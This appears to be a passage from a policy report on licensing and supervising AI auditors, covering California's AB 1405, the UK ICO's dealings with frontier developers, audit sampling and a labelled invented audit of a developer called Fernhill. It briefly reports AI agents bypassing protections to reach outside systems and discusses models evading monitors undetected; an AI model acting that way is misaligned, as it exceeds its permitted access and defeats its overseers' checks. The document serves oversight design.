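In most places, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. California will restrict part of the market from January 2029 under its second new law, AB 1405. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls an organisation needs to comply with state law. A team that investigates a model's behaviour for another purpose would apparently not need to register.

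To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the agency its qualifications, a short description of its services and the procedures it follows. California will keep unregistered firms out, as a licensing system does, but it will not test a firm's competence with an exam or require a minimum amount of experience, so the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is only half right to call this licensing. The designation under SB 813 is closer to a judgement of competence, but auditors can work without it. Virginia may go further, as its legislature has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. The coalition, which backed the California bills, expects a bill there in early 2027.

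The California registry is valuable mainly for the conduct it requires of auditors. An auditor may take reasonable pay from the company, but it cannot have any other interest that would be expected to impair its independence, or audit controls that it designed itself. It cannot assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. The people working on the audit cannot look for a job at the company until it ends. An earlier draft would have stopped them from taking one for a year afterwards, but the final law has no such waiting period.

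The auditor must also describe what it did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. This is a useful rule, similar to the one Apollo Research negotiated with OpenAI. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Customers will be able to look up the auditor, but not necessarily its findings.

The secrecy also weakens enforcement. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, but outsiders who have never seen the audit are unlikely to notice any misconduct to report. Complaints are a weak check under New York City's hiring law for much the same reason. In California, the best complaints will probably come from auditors' own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

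California treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and the content of reports, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants from following two sets of similar rules. However, those standards did not prevent accounting firms in Europe from declining to judge some of the most disputed duties of online platforms.

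### Whether to supervise the market now

Opponents say that California is acting too soon. The Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public hearings, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called a draft of AB 1405 premature because there are no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. She warned that a registry without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance has a similar objection to SB 813, fearing that the state will favour particular methods before anyone knows which are best. It would prefer California to use international standards and existing accreditation systems, in which a recognised body checks that an auditor is competent.

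They are right about the science. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers it notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. A strict licence issued in 2026 could have required every auditor to learn a method that was obsolete two years later. It might also have kept out small non-profits, which have done much of the best work so far.

Even a light scheme costs money. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors shared that cost equally through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The final scheme may be cheaper, and the legislature could pay for some of it another way, but a fee of that size would be a noticeable expense for an organisation with 20 staff.

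The argument for waiting is much weaker for conflicts of interest, because nobody needs a mature science of AI evaluation to know that auditors should not check their own work. AB 1405 has firm rules on independence, but auditors need only follow widely recognised standards for their methods "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That seems a sensible start, although the rules would be stronger if they limited a company's freedom to choose and dismiss its auditor. Cato counts that freedom as an advantage of the White House accord, because it avoids the problems of government licensing. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this freedom has a serious drawback, since the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them.

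Concern for their reputation does not always keep auditors honest. Some supporters of auditing rely on it, and the Transparency Coalition notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in an accounting scandal. But the risk of ruin did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving those accounts, and in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI, and Desai wants independent reviews of auditors' quality. A supervisor could review the files of a few finished audits each year and repeat some of the tests, much as the New York State Comptroller rechecked the city's reviews of employers.

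Many of the people calling for rules would profit from them, because compulsory audits create customers for audit firms and entry requirements keep out some of their competitors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. BABL AI, another audit firm, supported an early version of AB 1405, as Werner reported in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025). In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

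The opponents also have interests. The Business Software Alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which build or sell the systems that auditors would examine, and EY, which sells audits. These interests don't make either side wrong. The warning about undercutting fits what happened in Gujarat, where plants typically paid less than a proper audit would have cost. But a legislator should be more careful with an audit firm's advice on who may enter the market, which could protect the firm's income, than with its advice on disclosing conflicts of interest, which mostly restricts its own conduct.

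## Which parts of the data protection model carry over to frontier AI

The ICO already regulates how frontier AI developers use personal data, so its dealings with them come closest to a trial of the data protection model on these companies. It has questioned developers, named them publicly and obtained promises from them, but there is no public sign that it has audited any of them.

### The ICO's dealings with AI developers

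In January 2024 the ICO began a series of consultations on generative AI, which received over 200 responses. *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) reported a serious lack of transparency in the industry, especially about training data. The ICO set out its next steps in June 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *The ICO's AI and Biometrics Strategy*, the ICO would seek assurances from developers of foundation models (general models that companies adapt for many products), tell them what it expected, and act if a model caused harm or was likely to.

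The ICO picked 11 developers based on how likely they were to be breaking the law, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them had "made, or committed to make" changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its talks with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into its Grok AI system.

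TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the subjects as transparency, sensitive personal data, people's rights to see their data and to object to its use, and "legitimate interests". Legitimate interests is a legal basis for using personal data without consent when a company needs the data for a genuine purpose that people's own interests do not outweigh. Developers had often failed to show that they needed the data, or to explain whether they could have used something less intrusive, such as synthetic data. Some privacy notices contained vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data". In response, developers promised to update their assessments and privacy policies and to provide evidence that their approaches to training worked.

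Burt (2026), in *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*, describes the result as a commitment to follow data protection laws, which the companies had to do anyway. The ICO's wording also combines finished changes with promised ones, as its audit statistics do. But the regulator got concessions on the same subjects from ten competing companies, and says it is monitoring their progress.

The ICO calls this work supervision, and its announcement does not mention audits. In its March *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), the ICO said it was "seeking assurances" from the 11 developers. The developers gave these assurances to the regulator, whereas an auditor gives assurance to the readers of its report. The same update describes audits of police forces that use facial recognition, with published summaries for South Wales, Gwent, Essex and Leicestershire. A&O Shearman's *UK Information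 Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* had noted that the original plan included formal audits only for the police. In May, the ICO (2026) announced plans for the following year that include a code of practice and guidance on AI agents, but no audits of developers.

The ICO has since moved closer to AI safety. It has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent incidents in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and got into outside systems such as Hugging Face's. It wants to know what risk assessments and safeguards were in place at the time. A safety auditor would ask the same questions, but the ICO can pursue them only where they concern personal data.

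### Eight conditions

The ICO's audits depend on conditions that its own guides mostly take for granted. Frontier AI meets few of them in full.

| Condition | UK data protection | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Settled criteria | Mostly | Only for simple facts, such as whether a test took place |
| Auditors with skill and access | For most organisations | Few skilled auditors, and developers usually control access |
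| Legal secrecy | Yes | Mostly through private contracts |
| Power to compel | Yes | In the EU for some models, and in Illinois from 2028 |
| Public funding | Yes | Rarely |
| Findings that last until the follow-up | Often | For governance more than for models |
| Failures common enough to sample | Often | Not the most serious ones |
| Enough firms for anonymous reports | Yes | No |

### Criteria an auditor can apply

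In the Experian dispute, the ICO and a tribunal disagreed about a basic duty, even though British data protection has a statute, official guidance and decades of cases. Foundation models make the law even less certain. The ICO admits that current training practices make it technically challenging to comply with the law, and has raised the "boundaries of the law" with the government.

One difficulty is deciding whether a trained model contains personal data. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the ICO thinks this depends on whether someone could use the model to single out a person, link records about them or extract their data. The regulator decides case by case. Developers also need a separate legal justification for using sensitive data, and the ICO doubts that the most likely justifications would cover all such data in a training set. An auditor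 could therefore find a developer's paperwork complete and still be unable to confirm that its training was lawful.

Frontier AI safety has no body of law comparable to data protection law, but a regulator can still borrow the ICO's method of dealing with a broad duty. The ICO asked for a written assessment covering the specific purpose, the alternatives and the evidence that safeguards work, rather than trying to settle in the abstract whether a company's interests were "legitimate". A safety regulator could ask developers to name the threat that each safeguard addresses, explain why they chose it and provide test results. Auditors can check whether such a document exists and whether the evidence supports it, even before experts agree on how much risk is acceptable.

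The rating would then exclude the hardest judgement, whether the remaining risk is low enough. It would be better to say so in the audit report than to treat the developer's own threshold as an agreed standard.

### Skill and access

The ICO's auditors are generalists, which suits most of the organisations they visit. Most of the people who can design a test for deception in frontier AI or repeat a company's biology evaluations work at small non-profits, government institutes or the developers themselves. A regulator could combine legal powers with technical knowledge by appointing outside specialists to audit teams led by its own staff. The ICO's new power to demand a report by an approved expert already allows something similar.

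When the ICO assesses how risky an organisation is, it considers earlier internal and external audits and recognised accreditation. A frontier AI regulator could use METR's reviews in the same way and concentrate on the parts of a company that METR did not examine. It would have to check how much access the earlier assessors had, because a narrow review that found no problems might have missed some.

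Auditors will not always get an answer just by having access to a developer's data. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data. An auditor with access to every file would still face a vast collection that the developer had never catalogued. Developers should therefore be required to keep usable records before an audit begins, including the exact version of each model they test.

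### Secrecy, and reports without names

The legal duty of confidentiality for ICO staff is probably the easiest part of the data protection model to copy. Embedded evaluators mostly rely on contracts with the developer instead. If Parliament gave safety auditors a statutory duty of secrecy, the regulator rather than the company could decide what to withhold.

The law would need to be stricter about confidentiality, because leaked model weights could give a criminal the whole system, whereas a leaked audit file about a council can embarrass the council and harm the people whose details it contains. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or using AI tools to summarise material that auditors cannot see directly. With AI summaries, the auditors do not have to hold dangerous secrets, but they must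 trust the summaries.

Anonymous reporting is much harder to apply to frontier AI. The ICO could describe failings among 28 education-technology companies because readers were unlikely to guess which was which. With six or ten developers, a few technical details would identify the company. Even a vaguer report, saying only that two of ten developers guarded their model weights badly, would give thieves reason to try all ten and customers reason to distrust the eight careful ones.

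The ICO's October announcement names the ten developers but describes their changes collectively, so the public knows that DeepSeek made or promised some change but not which one. Withholding that detail may have helped persuade companies to cooperate, but customers cannot use the announcement to choose between them. For frontier AI, it would be better to publish each developer's name, ratings and overdue recommendations, and to keep the technical detail for the regulator and the company's board. The police audits show that the ICO can publish results by name while keeping the full report private.

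### Who pays

The ICO doesn't charge for its audits, so it has no fee to lose by criticising the organisations it audits. Copying this for frontier AI would cost little by the industry's standards. Auditing all 11 developers on the ICO's list once a year would cost $3.3 million to $6.6 million at AAL-1, and at least about $11 million at AAL-2, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The real costs could be several times higher and the scheme would still be affordable.

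Taxpayers don't have to pay for the audits. A 0.2% levy on a company with $500 million in revenue would raise $1 million, about the price of one AAL-2 audit. The money should go into a common fund and the regulator should choose the auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Public funding is less effective at finding qualified people quickly. A regulator can raise a levy in a year, but it cannot train several hundred specialists in that time, and developers may offer them higher salaries. The regulator might have to start with AAL-1 audits of every developer and deeper audits of only one or two.

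### How long a finding lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reported in 2026 that the leading model kept its position for a median of seven weeks. The ICO follows up on an audit after about six months, by which time the lead would have changed three or four times.

This calculation describes the industry as a whole rather than one company. A different developer may lead each time, and the company under audit may release only one of the leading models. It may also make dozens of product changes that never affect the ranking. The figure is still a useful warning, because if a follow-up checks only the old recommendations, a developer could receive full marks for repairing a system it had already replaced.

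The ICO's own programme had a version of this problem. The ICO spent 2025 and 2026 examining how developers trained their models on personal data. By the time it announced the results, the training questions still mattered, but what agents did after training had also become urgent, and the ICO was making enquiries about it.

Following up after six months is reasonable for governance, staff training and complaint handling. Findings about a model need the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose, and must be checked again when something important changes. A regulator could keep the ICO's fixed follow-up as a deadline, so that a company could not postpone the next visit by claiming that nothing had changed.

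### What a sample can miss

Auditors often check a sample of records. If a control fails in a fraction *p* of cases and the auditors choose *n* cases at random, their chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This assumes the failures are independent and the auditors recognise a failure when they see it.

Suppose that a developer's security team must approve every request to use a model's weights, but that it skips the approval in 2% of cases. An auditor who checks ten requests has an 18% chance of finding a skipped approval (1 − 0.98^10). With 100 requests the chance rises to 87%. Rarer failures need much larger samples:

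| Share of cases in which the control fails | 10 records | 100 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Many data protection failures are common enough for an auditor to find in a small sample. Some need no sample, since an auditor can learn that a company has never written an impact assessment by asking. The frontier AI failures that worry people most may be too rare for small samples to catch, but a single one, such as an unauthorised copy of a model, could matter more than many late forms.

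A clean sample can also be less reassuring than it seems. If auditors check 100 records and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a filter that screens a million requests a day would fail about 30,000 times a day.

Frontier developers are easier to audit in one respect, because they make few of their most important decisions each year. A company might release five models in a year, and auditors can read the records for all five. For controls that operate millions of times, auditors need automatic checks of the complete logs, with people re-checking a random sample of the results. The mistakes that AI agents made in the Hugging Face investigation show why the human check matters.

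Neither method helps with a failure that has not happened yet. A developer may have no record of a model evading its monitors either because none has tried or because one did so undetected. Auditors have to provoke the failure, for example by instructing a test model to hide something and checking whether the company's staff notice. Data protection auditors also test controls, but they rarely have to consider that the system they are testing might be working against them.

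### Whether compulsion makes companies less frank

The clearest legal gap in Britain is the lack of a power to compel audits. A new law could create that power in a few clauses, but it would still be hard to use against a company whose engineers and servers are in California. It would need to cover information and remote systems as well as British offices, and carry a penalty large enough to matter to a foreign company.

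Supporters of voluntary audits worry that such a power would make companies less frank. An engineer who thinks of the auditor as an adviser may mention a problem nobody asked about. If the same conversation could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will tell the engineer to answer only the question. The ICO's compulsory audits, where companies may bring lawyers to interviews, already show signs of this formality. The ICO also stopped its cooperative work with xAI when it began enforcement, which suggests that the two can be hard to combine.

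The opposite argument is that companies volunteer because they know the regulator could compel them. In *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, the ICO promised to work with developers but said it would "not hesitate" to use its formal powers against reckless or evasive organisations. It later promised to keep working with developers that "engage constructively", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. Together, the threat and the promise give a company good reason to respond when the regulator first writes to it.

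Two comparisons lend this argument some support. DeepSeek did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey, but it made or promised changes for the ICO, which can fine it. The ICO also audited 11 companies in 2022/23 alone, compared with only 16 in the two and a half years to 2012, when it was still asking for wider powers to compel audits. Neither comparison is strong, because the ICO asked DeepSeek for different things from the survey, and by 2022 it could also impose larger fines and had a new children's code to enforce.

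Part of the disagreement comes from treating participation and frankness as one thing. Suppose ten developers have ten serious problems each. If there is no power to compel audits, six developers agree to one and are frank enough for the auditors to find eight problems at each, or 48 in all. If there is such a power, all ten take part but say less, and the auditors find six problems at each, or 60 in all. In this example, compulsion reveals more unless the auditors find fewer than five problems per company. The companies that would have refused may also have more problems, which would strengthen the case for compulsion.

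The total could mislead, though, if the worst problems go unmentioned. This risk is greater in frontier AI than in data protection. An ICO auditor knows which documents a company should have and can ask for them, but an AI auditor may depend on an employee to mention a strange result that nobody outside the company would think to look for.

It is probably better to keep the power but limit its effect on honest companies. The law could rule out fines for problems that a developer reports promptly and fixes, unless the developer caused serious harm or had already promised to fix the same problem. It could reserve the heaviest penalties for lying, destroying records and refusing access. Employees would need separate protection, because an amnesty for the company would not stop a manager from punishing the person who spoke up. The ICO already tends to give cooperative organisations advice rather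 than fines, but a lawyer will trust a written rule more than a regulator's usual practice.

### A worked example: Fernhill

In this example, both the developer, Fernhill, and the law are invented. A regulator has put together a team of its own staff and outside specialists, paid from a levy. The team finishes an AAL-2 audit of Fernhill on 1 March 2027 and rates five scope areas on the ICO's four-step scale.

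| Scope area | Evidence | Rating | Main recommendation | Re-check | What triggers an earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | The auditors repeated 20 tests and matched Fernhill's results in 19. Nobody had kept the model version behind the other result. | Reasonable | Save the exact version behind every result | 1 September 2027 | A new model, or new tools for an existing one |
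| Internal use of models | Staff used an unreleased model for six weeks, with its safeguards off, before anyone assessed the risk. | Very limited | Restrict the model now, and assess every model before staff use it | 15 March 2027 | Any new internal model, or wider permissions |
| Security of model weights | Four of the 40 people with access no longer needed it. | Limited | Remove their access and review the list monthly | 1 April 2027 | An attempted theft, or a move to another data centre |
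| Incident reporting | The log had 12 incidents. In interviews, staff described two more. | Limited | Let staff report directly to the safety team, and search for other missing cases | 1 June 2027 | A serious incident, or a complaint from staff |
| Governance | Minutes and interviews agree that the safety committee approved all five releases and delayed one. | High | Record members' objections as well as the decision | 1 March 2028 | A change to the committee's powers or to the safety framework |

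The auditors could check all five releases and all 40 people, so they did not rely on samples for governance or access to the weights. They learned of the two missing incidents from interviews, so that finding depended on employees being frank. Fernhill's committee did its job for public releases, but nobody had asked it to approve internal use.

The regulator publishes the ratings, Fernhill's name and the depth of the audit together. It keeps the list of people with access to the weights confidential.

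Now suppose that Fernhill accepts the recommendations but refuses to let the auditors back on 15 March to check its internal models. The steps would follow the ICO's:

1. The regulator asks for cooperation within two days, and publishes the fact that it could not confirm the repair.
2. If Fernhill still refuses, the regulator issues a notice that lists the systems, records and groups of staff it needs to see. Because staff may still be using the model without safeguards, it sets the urgent deadline of seven days instead of the usual 28.
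3. If Fernhill misses the deadline and no court has changed it, the regulator fines it and asks for a warrant.
4. If the auditors then find that staff are still using the model without an assessment, the regulator orders Fernhill to stop until it has done one.

The last step works only if the law itself requires an assessment before internal use, because this regulator, like the ICO, could not enforce optional advice.

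The ordinary deadline of 28 days would also need to be shorter for frontier AI, because it is more than half of the seven weeks that a leading model typically keeps its position. An appeal could last much longer. Even if Fernhill lost its appeal, it could have finished using the model before the auditors saw it. The law should therefore require a developer to preserve the model and its logs from the day the notice arrives, and let the regulator restrict the model's use while a tribunal decides.
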